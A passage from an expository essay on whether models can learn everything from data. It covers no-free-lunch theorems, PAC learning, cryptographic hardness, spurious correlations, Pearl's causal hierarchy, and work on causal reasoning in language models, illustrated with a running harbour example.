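Her five observations rule out 248 of the 256 rules. The eight that still fit cover every possible set of outcomes for the three unseen rows. One sensible rule among them, "the quay floods when at least two conditions hold", predicts a flood in all three. Another sensible one, "the quay floods when an onshore wind meets low pressure", predicts a flood only in the last row.

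Say that a learner picks the first rule and predicts three floods. Among the eight remaining rules, one makes all three predictions right, three make two of them right, three make one right, and one makes none right. The average number of correct predictions is

$$\frac{1\cdot 3 + 3\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0}{8} = 1.5$$

out of three, which is what a coin would achieve. Any other set of predictions gives the same counts in the same proportions. A learner who deliberately predicts the opposite of whatever the pattern suggests therefore does just as well on average.

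*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates the general result with two scientists who choose among the same favourite methods. Scientist A uses cross-validation. She hides part of her data, tests each method on the hidden part, and keeps the method with the smallest error. Scientist B runs the same test but keeps the method with the largest error. Averaged over all possible rules, B predicts unseen cases as well as A does. Anyone who prefers A, as every working scientist would, is assuming something about which rules the world contains. According to Wolpert, nobody has ever formally stated that assumption.

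The result depends on giving every possible rule equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, follow earlier critics in objecting that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all eight remaining rules are equally likely, each unseen row is a fair coin toss whatever the other rows contain, so studying the other rows doesn't help predict it. Wolpert says he uses the equal weighting only as a tool and does not recommend it as a belief about the world, but he still expects users of a learning method to justify the weighting that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify his own weighting too, and they see little reason to suppose that the universe's rules come from any probability distribution.

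They defend a weaker claim that needs no averaging. For every method that goes from data alone to predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. In the flood example, for any learner there is a rule that contradicts all three of its predictions. If that rule is true, the learner gets all three wrong, and another learner that happens to pick that rule gets all three right. So no method that uses only data can succeed wherever some method can, and every learner needs an inductive bias.

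This does not show that learning is impossible, and the harbour master could wait until she had seen all eight rows. But waiting quickly becomes impossible as the number of conditions grows. With 300 conditions there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model of an economy or a cell has to predict combinations it has never seen, and its bias will affect those predictions.

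### Whether simple rules are a good bet

Defenders of learning from data can reply that the world does not look like a random draw of rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data mostly follow simple rules and that neural networks prefer simple rules too. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of the data. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure, since at most about one string in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. Yet when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets, the compressed labels and the network together were usually much smaller than the original labels.

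To test whether networks prefer simplicity in general, the researchers took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small picture, and gave the pictures to a network designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated, so the design was badly suited to the task, but the network still predicted unseen rows well. The researchers also tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as $i$ counts up from zero. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest expression, and this preference for simpler sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3.

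These experiments are good evidence that one kind of learner can do well on many kinds of data, but not that it will do well on all the data that matter. People built those tables because they expected to find a pattern, so the collection leaves out subjects where nobody could find one. Researchers also disagree about how widely the preference helps. Damien Teney and colleagues have argued that the bias of standard networks is nearly ideal for images but poorly suited to tables. Goldblum and colleagues had to choose a language of expressions for measuring simplicity, so Goodman's problem applies here too. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) has the same difficulty, since it ties the standard practice of keeping a network's weights small during training to a strong preference for short programs.

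### Whether the bias comes from data

The thesis is about what a model could learn from data, so it matters where the bias comes from. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with copies of GPT-2 that had learned nothing, because their parameters were still random. The copies generated sequences of ten symbols, each a 0 or a 1. Sequences that repeat a short block, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, came up exponentially more often than irregular ones. Copies trained on text had an even stronger bias toward repetition, so training added to a bias that the network's design had already supplied.

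A defender could answer that the design also came from data, since engineers kept the designs that worked on real problems. This is partly right, but an engineer who keeps what worked, like scientist A, assumes that success on past problems will carry over to new ones. Data on past problems cannot establish that, for the reason Hume gave. A program that learned its own bias from thousands of earlier problems would need the same assumption, so learning starts from a preference that did not come from data, however far back it goes. Wolpert proves a version of his theorem for such programs too. He compares methods across all possible distributions of problems and again finds that none does best overall.

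This weakens the thesis less than it may seem. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits into 280 characters of code (with a large software library behind it), so people may not have to supply very much. Domingos could accept all of this, because he expected learning to depend partly on the right algorithm, and an algorithm always has a bias. But a large enough model and enough data are not sufficient, because the model also needs a bias that suits the world, and no amount of data can guarantee that it has one.

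### What learning theory guarantees

Once a learner has restricted the rules it will consider, mathematicians can prove that learning works. The best-known framework is probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner starts with a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible rules that contains the true one. It sees $m$ cases with the right answers, drawn independently from some unknown distribution, and picks any rule in $\mathcal{H}$ that fits them all. The aim is a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future cases, and the learner accepts a small risk $\delta$ of ending up with a worse one. Enough cases for this are

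$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of rules in the class.

To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. A bad rule fits one random case with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits $m$ independent cases with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is below $|\mathcal{H}|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, this chance is below $\delta$ once $m$ reaches the bound.

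If the learner considers only rules that it can write down in 100 bits, there are at most $2^{100}$ of them, and about 7,600 cases are enough for an error of 1 percent and a risk of one in a thousand. If it considers every possible rule on 30 yes-or-no conditions, there are $2^{2^{30}}$ rules, and the bound rises to about 74 billion cases, far more than the roughly one billion possible combinations of conditions. The guarantee is therefore worthless without a restriction on the rules, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch argument.

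Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, since a threshold can be any number. Mathematicians measure the flexibility of such a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which it can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes if the water is between $a$ and $b$ metres" can produce any answers for two heights, but they cannot produce yes, no, yes for three, so their VC dimension is 2. A PAC guarantee that holds for every distribution is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Counting a class's adjustable numbers doesn't reliably measure its flexibility. A suitable family of sine curves has only one adjustable number but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any pattern of answers.

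The guarantee also requires that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, which Aaronson considers the most serious drawback of the theory. He compares PAC learning to preparing for an exam by solving last year's problems. A learner that meets the bound on the harbour record has a guarantee for next year in the same harbour, but loses it when the town builds its wall, because the distribution changes. PAC learning makes the weak version of the thesis defensible for restricted classes of rules, but does not support the middle version.

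Large neural networks do not meet the conditions for even the weak version. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a set of training images with random ones. Standard networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. Networks of the same design, trained on the true labels, predicted new images well. A class of rules that can fit random labels is far too flexible for the classical guarantee to apply, so something else must explain why the networks trained on true labels predicted well.

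The usual explanation is that training picks a simple rule from the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of rules, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual rule. They suspect that the word "simplicity" makes an assumption about the world look like a principle of method.

Goldblum and colleagues use a theorem showing that a rule will probably do well on new cases from the same distribution if it fits a large dataset and has a short description in a language chosen beforehand. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this helps only when a short rule fits, which depends on the data. The theorem therefore explains why a compressible network that fits the data can be trusted on similar cases, but not why compressible networks so often fit real-world data.

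### Rules that nobody can find in time

The PAC bound covers the number of examples a learner needs, but not the time it takes to find a rule that fits them. Cryptography shows that this time can be impractically long. Suppose a function uses a secret 128-bit key to answer yes or no to each input. There are $2^{128}$ possible keys, so by the PAC bound about 9,600 examples contain enough information to learn the function to within 1 percent. But a learner that tried a trillion keys per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Cryptographers believe that many of the functions they use are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient method can tell their answers from coin tosses without the key. If so, an efficient learner could do no better than guess, even though the rule is short and the data determine it almost completely.

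Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that the difficulty extends to problems that look nothing like ciphers. One involves regular languages, which are so simple that a machine with fixed memory can check their sentences. The problem is to work out the grammar of such a language from random examples of correct and incorrect sentences. Aaronson explains that any efficient method that always solved this problem would also break widely used codes such as RSA.

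These results rest on the unproven assumption that the codes are secure. They also concern the hardest cases, and a problem that is intractable in those cases can be easy in the ones people meet. Children learn languages, for example. Training works on the tides because a slightly better estimate of a wave's size gives a slightly smaller error, so the computer can improve its estimate step by step. This does not work on a good cipher, because a key with one wrong bit does as badly as a random key. Nobody has shown that cells or economies are hard to learn in this way, and unlike ciphers, they were not designed to be.

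Taken literally, the claim that a model could learn every relationship in the world is false if modern cryptography is secure, because encrypted messages are part of the world. More data would not help, and a computer twice as fast could only search keys one bit longer in the same time. A defender of the thesis can reasonably say that ciphers are not among the "important" relationships, but still has to show that the important ones are easier to find.

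### A problem that the axioms of mathematics leave open

Shai Ben-David and colleagues found a stranger limit in *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (2019). In their example, a website's owner must choose advertisements for future visitors after seeing a sample of visitors. In the mathematical version, each visitor is a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many of these numbers. After a fixed number of draws, the learner must name a finite set that contains at least, say, two thirds of the probability. The learner must succeed at least two thirds of the time, whatever the distribution is.

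Whether any learner can do this depends on the sizes of infinite sets. There are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are whole numbers, and a successful learner exists exactly when only finitely many sizes of infinity lie between the two (or none, as the continuum hypothesis states). Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, and their methods show the same for the existence of a successful learner. So no general measure of the same kind as the VC dimension can identify the learnable problems in every setting.

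The proof has no direct bearing on tides or markets. It counts any mathematical function as a learner, including functions that no computer could run, and it requires infinitely many possible visitors. The harbour gauge distinguishes only 400 heights, so a learner could name all 400 without looking at any data, and its set would contain all the probability. The same method works for every digital record, because each has limited precision. Ben-David and colleagues refuted the hope for one complete mathematical theory of learnability, but the thesis does not need such a theory.

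### Patterns that size alone produces

Anderson expected correlations to need no further explanation once there was enough data. Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo answered that view in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017) with theorems about patterns that every sufficiently large collection must contain. For example, however nine consecutive days are marked "high" or "low", three evenly spaced days will have the same mark. The sequence high, high, low, low, high, high, low, low avoids this for eight days, but a ninth day marked high matches the first and fifth, and one marked low matches the seventh and eighth. A theorem by Bartel van der Waerden extends this to patterns of any length, and related theorems do the same for relationships among several quantities, so a long enough record will contain such patterns regardless of what produced it.

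Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it would also turn up in random data, and they conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious. "Most" here refers to all possible databases, nearly all of which are random. Real databases are not a fair sample of these, so the conclusion has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch average. The patterns that a database must contain because of its size are also small. Six evenly spaced days with the same mark are certain to appear only once there are 1,132 days of records, which is more than three years. The theorems also guarantee only that a pattern exists somewhere in the data, and give no reason to expect it to continue.

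That makes many spurious correlations easy to expose with fresh data. Suppose an analyst compares every pair among 1,000 unrelated series of numbers, 499,500 pairs in all. If unrelated pairs pass her test by chance one time in a thousand, it will flag about 500 of them. If she repeats the test for those 500 on new data, she can expect at most one to pass again. But the new data have to be data she hasn't already used, and she has to keep count of how many pairs she tried.

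Abrahão, Cavassane and colleagues (2023), in *A simplicity bubble problem and zemblanity in digitally intermediated societies*, argue that checks of this kind have a limit. In a world whose computable laws the learner does not know, a large dataset can lead the learner to a rule that passes every test on the available data but fails on future cases. They prove that, for a given learner and body of theory, the probability of such a deceptive dataset never falls below a certain constant, however much data there is. But that constant can be extremely small. If longer programs are less likely, as under Solomonoff's prior, a world complicated enough to fool a large model may be very improbable. The proof rules out certainty, as Hume had already done, but gives no reason to think that deception is common.

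Some misleading correlations also persist in new data. The correlation between ships at the quay and high water, for example, will appear in any new records from the same harbour.

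## Learning causes from observations

A lasting correlation, like the one between ships and high water, is enough for forecasting but not for deciding how to act. The middle version of the thesis therefore depends on whether a learner can find causes in records of past events.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level, seeing, includes questions such as how likely it is that a patient's headache has gone, given that she took aspirin. The answer is an ordinary conditional probability, $P(Y \mid X = x)$, where $X$ records whether she took aspirin and $Y$ whether the headache went. The next level, doing, asks how likely the headache is to go if she takes an aspirin now, which is the probability after an intervention, $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. The top level, imagining,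 asks whether a headache that went after she took aspirin would have gone anyway. Pearl writes this as $P(Y_{X=0} = 1 \mid X = 1, Y = 1)$, where $Y_{X=0}$ is the value that $Y$ would have had without the aspirin.

The mathematics starts from a structural causal model, a list of mechanisms that each compute one quantity from its causes and random factors outside the model. To find the effect of setting $X$ to 1, written $do(X = 1)$, one replaces the mechanism for $X$ with the constant 1 and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

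Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use an invented disease to show how much the three levels can differ. A quarter of the patients have an unobservable natural resistance. Of these, 95 percent have high blood pressure, and none of the other patients do. Doctors give a drug to 90 percent of the patients with high blood pressure and 10 percent of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive.

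In the hospital's records, 74 percent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 percent of untreated ones. Yet 25 percent would survive if everybody got the drug, and 40 percent would if nobody did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors gave it mostly to patients it suits. At the level of imagining, only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 89 percent of the untreated survivors would have died with it. No experiment can measure these two figures directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has already died untreated.

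The middle version of the thesis is a claim about doing, and the strong version reaches into the level of imagining.

### Identical records, different causes

Suppose the harbour master sorts her readings by whether the quay is busy ($X = 1$) and whether the water is high ($Y = 1$), and finds these proportions:

| | High water ($Y = 1$) | Low water ($Y = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy quay ($X = 1$) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
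| Quiet quay ($X = 0$) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When the quay is busy, the water is high with probability $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. At least three sets of mechanisms produce exactly this table:

- Ships raise the water. A coin toss decides whether the quay is busy, and the water level matches it 80 percent of the time.
- High water brings ships. A coin toss decides the water level, and the quay matches it 80 percent of the time.
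- A lock-keeper, who appears nowhere in the records, moves both. He tosses the coin to decide whether to open a gate. The quay is busy exactly when the gate is open, and the water level matches the gate 80 percent of the time.

Suppose somebody tows ships in until the quay is full. If ships raise the water level, $P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 1)) = 0.8$. If high water brings ships, or the gate affects both, towing ships in doesn't change the water level, and the probability is 0.5.

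More readings would not help, and Bayes' rule shows why. For two models $M_1$ and $M_2$,

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(M_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid M_1)}{P(\text{data} \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

Every possible set of readings has the same probability under all three models, so the first fraction on the right is always 1. A learner who initially thinks one model is three times as likely as another will still think so after a trillion readings. Unlike the green and grue hypotheses, whose predictions diverge in 2030, these models make the same predictions for as long as nobody interferes.

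People already know about ships and water, so they reject the idea that ships raise the water. With the labels removed, they would have no reason to reject it. Recording which change came first would help a little. If the quay always filled before the water rose, high water could not have brought the ships, but the lock-keeper could still have caused both.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that this is the normal situation. Write $M \sim_1 M'$ if two models give the same probabilities to everything an observer could see, $M \sim_2 M'$ if they also agree about every intervention, and $M \sim_3 M'$ if they agree about every counterfactual as well. Let $M^*$ be the true model. Level $j$ "collapses" to a lower level $i$ if

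$$M^* \sim_i M \;\Rightarrow\; M^* \sim_j M \quad \text{for every model } M \text{ of the same observed quantities}$$

A collapse means that complete knowledge of the lower level settles every question at the higher one. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the true models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. A collapse therefore "almost never" occurs, in the same sense that a dart thrown at a board almost never lands on one exact point chosen beforehand. If the true model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be 0.

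Observations and experiments together can sometimes determine the answer to every counterfactual question, as when $X$ is a coin toss and $Y$ copies $X$. But observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention. As Bareinboim and colleagues explain, every model has a rival that matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention. If the quantities are correlated, the rival has one hidden cause that drives them all.

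If two variables are uncorrelated, the rival explanation has to include an effect that the data don't reveal. Suppose half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and the records show no correlation between the two. The treatment may do nothing. Alternatively, there may be two hidden traits, each present in half of the patients independently of the other. Patients with the first trait always recover, those with only the second recover only if treated, and those with neither never recover. The patients who take the treatment are those with both traits or neither. The records would be the same in either case, but in the second, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

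The theorem holds even if the learner knows all the observational probabilities exactly, which is more than any finite dataset provides. So it also applies to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and a learner cannot overcome this limit with more parameters or computation.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking this as a proof that causal inference is impossible. Much of their field is about drawing causal conclusions from observations plus some assumptions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright put the requirement as "no causes in, no causes out". This requirement isn't specific to Pearl's notation. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare three frameworks for the subject and also hold that conclusions about interventions require assumptions that ordinary statistical analysis doesn't need.

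### When observation is enough

The hospital records from the invented disease do contain the drug's true effect, for an analyst who knows how to look. Treated and untreated patients differ because doctors chose by blood pressure. So she can compare patients with the same blood pressure and then average over the whole population:

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\,P(Z = z)$$

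Here $Z$ is blood pressure. Researchers call this back-door adjustment because it blocks the route by which resistance affects both the choice of treatment and survival. In the records, all treated patients with high blood pressure survive, as do 1.64 percent of treated patients without it. In the population, 23.75 percent of people have high blood pressure, so the formula gives $1 \times 0.2375 + 0.0164 \times 0.7625 = 0.25$, the correct answer. The misleading figure of 74 percent comes from using the proportion of treated patients with high blood pressure, about 74 percent, instead of the proportion in the population.

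If the hospital had not recorded blood pressure, this calculation would be impossible. The analyst must also know to adjust for blood pressure, since adjusting for everything available can make the estimate worse. Suppose that ships arrive late only because of fog or engine trouble. Every late ship that met no fog must have had engine trouble, so an analyst who adjusts for lateness by comparing only late ships will find that fog seems to protect engines. Whether to adjust for a quantity depends on whether it is a cause or an effect, which is the kind of thing the analyst was trying to find out. In an interview, Pearl (2022) said that machine learning excels at the arithmetic once somebody has found the right formula, but is "almost helpless" at finding it.

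A natural experiment requires less knowledge of the causes, because the groups being compared were formed almost at random. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared houses in south London that got their water from two companies. Both companies had pipes in the same streets and served rich and poor households. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, and the Southwark and Vauxhall company had not. In the first seven weeks of a cholera epidemic, there were 37 deaths per 10,000 houses among Lambeth's customers and 315 among Southwark and Vauxhall's. Snow's data were passive, since he did not assign the water. They were so informative because of how the pipes came to be there, which a table of deaths and addresses wouldn't have included.

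Causal discovery programs are more ambitious, since they try to infer causes from patterns of correlation. For example, a basin may fill when it rains or when somebody opens a sluice. If the two are unconnected, rain and the sluice are uncorrelated, but on days when the basin is full and it hasn't rained, the sluice must have been open. When two quantities are unrelated in general but related once the value of a third is known, this suggests that the third is their common effect. Other arrangements are harder to tell apart. If $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $C$, the pattern of correlations is the same as if $C$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $A$, or if $B$ causes both $A$ and $C$. These programs therefore often recover only parts of the causal diagram.

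They also need assumptions. A common one is that no hidden cause drives two of the recorded quantities. Another, called faithfulness, is that causal connections do not cancel out so exactly that they leave no correlation. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a result that such cancellations have measure zero for any given causal diagram, much like the exceptions to the hierarchy theorem. But a competent sluice-keeper produces them on purpose. If he lets out exactly as much water as the rain brings in, the water level stays constant, so it correlates with neither the rain nor the sluice, although both affect it strongly. Thermostats do the same to room temperature, and the body does it to its own temperature.

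Under stronger assumptions, observations can even reveal which of two quantities causes the other. Suppose $X$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, and $Y$ is $X$ plus an error equally likely to take any value from $-1$ to $1$. The possible values of $Y$ span a width of 2 for every value of $X$, but the width of the range of possible $X$ values depends on $Y$. If $Y$ is 5, then $X$ lies between 4 and 6, but if $Y$ is 10.9, then $X$ lies between 9.9 and 10. So the error does not depend on the cause only in the model where $X$ causes $Y$. If both $X$ and the error followed the bell curve, the data would fit both directions equally well. More generally, observations identify every model with linear relationships, errors that are not bell-shaped, and no hidden common causes, a result that Ibeling and Icard also cite.

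A program can use such assumptions as its inductive bias, so nobody has to draw the causal diagram for it. But it can't confirm them from the same records. Ibeling and Icard prove a strong form of this for inferring counterfactuals from experiments, showing that no statistical test could verify an assumption that would justify such inferences in general. They compare their result to the no-free-lunch theorems. Developers could favour the assumptions that worked on earlier causal problems, but they would need experiments to learn which ones had worked.

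### Causes that people have already written down

Defenders of large language models have a better reply, which is that a gauge records only what happened, whereas books and websites also contain the results of experiments and plain statements of what causes what. Matej Zečević and Moritz Willig took this reply seriously, although they sided with Pearl. In *Causal Parrots*, they and their colleagues (2023) wrote that the hierarchy theorem seems to disprove the scaling hypothesis, but that it has a loophole, because the causal assumptions it requires may themselves be part of the data.

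Zečević and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature. A researcher could collect measurements from many mountains and use a causal discovery method to conclude that higher altitude makes the air colder. A language model can get the same fact from an encyclopedia article. It learns only a correlation, that certain words follow others, but the words express a causal fact that somebody else established. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models are reciting such facts when they answer causal questions correctly, and call them "causal parrots". A model that learns this way will also pick up false statements, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Their tests on 2023 models suggested that the models were poor even at reciting causal facts.

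*Causal Parrots* opens with the claim that language models "cannot be causal", which is hard to reconcile with its own definitions. By those definitions, a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever it got the fact. A model that answers a question about altitude correctly because it has read the answer therefore counts as causal for that question. The definitions still leave room for a narrower claim, that a model which only repeats what it has read can report effects that people have found and written down, but can't supply one that nobody has.

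Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, dispute even that limit. They point out that data a learner receives passively can still come from experiments. The results of a clinical trial, for example, are evidence of cause and effect even for someone who only reads about them. A learner that reads about many experiments might also learn how to experiment, and could then discover causes nobody has described.

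To test this, they built small worlds of five quantities, A to E, with new causal links in each one. An expert program first changed every quantity in turn and noted the results. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. A neural network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of the recorded worlds. The researchers then put the network into worlds where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It experimented, found the link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler ones, two of which used only correlations.

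A second version had ten quantities, and a signal marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations it had never seen the expert try.

In a third test, networks learned from recordings in which the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict sentences explaining that the object was correct because of its shape, and others learned to predict explanations about texture. When the three features were later separated, each group chose objects by the feature named in its explanations, which had supplied the information missing from the rewards.

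Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They described a similar game to it in words and showed it four worked examples. The feature that mattered was always one of the same two in the examples, but it was the third in the test. Chinchilla chose suitable experiments and used the results correctly, but only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

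These results refute the view that a passively trained system can only repeat the causal facts it has read. But they support the thesis less than they may appear to, because the network learned only a method from passive data and then got the new causal facts by acting. A follow-up test confirmed that watching was not enough at that stage. The recordings also showed a competent expert doing a complete set of experiments every time, which is far better training than most text offers. Lampinen and colleagues add that their worlds were tiny and had no feedback loops, and that they still expect active learning to work better.

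So the hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning causes from text. A model trained on text can learn the results of any intervention that people have tried and reported, and can infer the results of others from the theories people wrote down. For the rest, it needs either assumptions or new experiments, which take time and money.

### What capable agents must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind concern what a system must already have learned if it copes well with change, rather than what it can learn from data.

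*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent whose single decision affects its reward but not its surroundings. Somebody changes the surroundings by fixing a quantity or altering its value by some rule, perhaps only with a certain probability, and the agent knows what the change was. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, then in almost all cases its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the complete causal model of everything that influences its reward. If its choices fall slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction has an error proportional to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with the causal model can work out the best choice after each change.

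The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches its bet. In the busy quay example, somebody has filled the quay with towed ships, and the agent must bet on whether the water is high. With probability $q$, somebody has also drained the harbour. If ships raise the water, the chance of high water is $0.8(1-q)$, so an optimal agent bets on high water until $q$ reaches 0.375 and on low water after that. If high water brings ships, the chance is $0.5(1-q)$, and the agent bets on low water as soon as $q$ is above zero. Anyone who knows where the agent switches can calculate whether the probability of high water after towing alone is 0.8 or 0.5.

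Defenders of scaling could use this theorem to argue that current systems cope with many new situations, so they must have causal models, and their data must therefore have been sufficient. But the theorem applies only to agents that perform well under interventions on every relevant quantity, and nobody has shown that a language model meets that condition for an economy or a hospital. The theorem also does not show how the agent got its causal model. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, however strong the incentive.

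Their theorem and the hierarchy theorem together therefore limit what can be learned from records. When $q = 0.2$, the chance of high water is 0.64 if ships raise the water and 0.40 if high water brings ships, so the right bet differs. The records are the same in both cases, so training on them produces the same agent, and its bet will be wrong in one of the cases. Only an assumption or some information about an intervention could help it.

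Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent sees the state of the environment, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a fixed probability. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, and its success rate on each is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Then its choices reveal the probability $P$ of every transition, with an error of at most

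$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with $P = 0.5$ and an optimal agent, goals of 51 steps limit the error to 0.1, and goals of 5,001 steps to 0.01. The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, it might have to choose between making an action succeed more than six times in ten tries and making it succeed at most six times. Its choice shows which outcome is more likely, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability.

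An agent that optimizes only for the next step needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that the transition probabilities cannot be inferred from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind. *General agents contain world models* covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden ones.

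The researchers tested their method by training an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then recovering the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them. But the agent's training data came from a randomized experiment, since the actions were chosen at random, and the records of a harbour or an economy contain no such experiment.

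Pursuing new goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with changed conditions. An agent can reach every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it may need to know once somebody interferes with one of them. Richens and colleagues think their theorem both explains AI's abilities and implies a limit on them. If a general agent must have an accurate model of the world, training one is at least as hard as learning that model, which is difficult when causes are hidden and data are limited.

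### Testing language models

Tests of causal reasoning in language models mostly measure a narrower skill than learning causes from data. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues published CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes the causal links and gives the probabilities needed for the answer. GPT-4 answered about 62 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and about 70 percent when the prompt led it through the steps of the calculation. In another test that year, Jin and colleagues told seventeen models which of several unnamed quantities correlate and asked which cause which. The models did little better than chance. Further training improved their results, but the improvement did not hold when the researchers changed the quantities' labels or reworded the questions.

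Those models are long out of date. A failure of this kind also isn't evidence of a limit on what can be learned from data, because both tests include all the information needed to answer correctly, and a short program can solve them perfectly.

*METER* (2026) has 4,145 samples, each with one passage and questions about it at three levels. The model must find the causal relations in the passage, predict how a new event would change the outcome, and say what would have happened if the past had been different. In one example, a patient has a blocked artery, and the model must infer that a certain procedure would clear the blockage and restore blood flow. Because the questions at every level are about the same passage, researchers can see where a model's reasoning fails. But the passage supplies the causal rules, so a high score would show that a model can apply causal knowledge but not that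 it can learn any from observations.

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, still describes current models' abilities as limited. One failure it lists is causal hallucination, in which a model asserts a causal link that doesn't exist, and it finds that researchers know too little about why this happens. It also says that most work so far has dealt with the meaning of causal language, and calls for more work on interventions and counterfactuals. *ACED-Bench* (2026) goes further in that direction by evaluating how agents built on language models acquire causal evidence and act on it.

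A test of the thesis would have to give a model records of unfamiliar quantities, with no causal statements, and ask what an intervention would do. Some of the questions should be impossible to answer from the records. For example, if the model were given the table of $X$ and $Y$ without the harbour labels, both 0.8 and 0.5 would be wrong answers, because the table doesn't determine what would happen if $X$ were set to 1. The model should say so, and might propose setting $X$ to 1 and observing $Y$.

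## Inference from few observations and the need for new ones

Setting $X$ to 1 and waiting to see what happens to $Y$ takes time, sometimes years. A learner that needed very few observations would avoid most of that wait. In *That Alien Message* (2008), which is mostly a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such a learner is possible.

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second, timed to look regular only from Earth. People record the changes as ones and zeros, collecting 4,194,304 of them in about seven weeks. The sequence nearly repeats itself every 16,384 bits, which suggests the rows of a grid. After years of work, two theories survive. The grid either shows objects in five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change step by step according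 to fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years later. It fits the first theory if some of the objects have moved slightly, and it looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid shows how the objects' motion is changing, and by the fifth the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see. The senders turn out to be not very intelligent beings who are running humanity as a simulation, and humanity outwits them.

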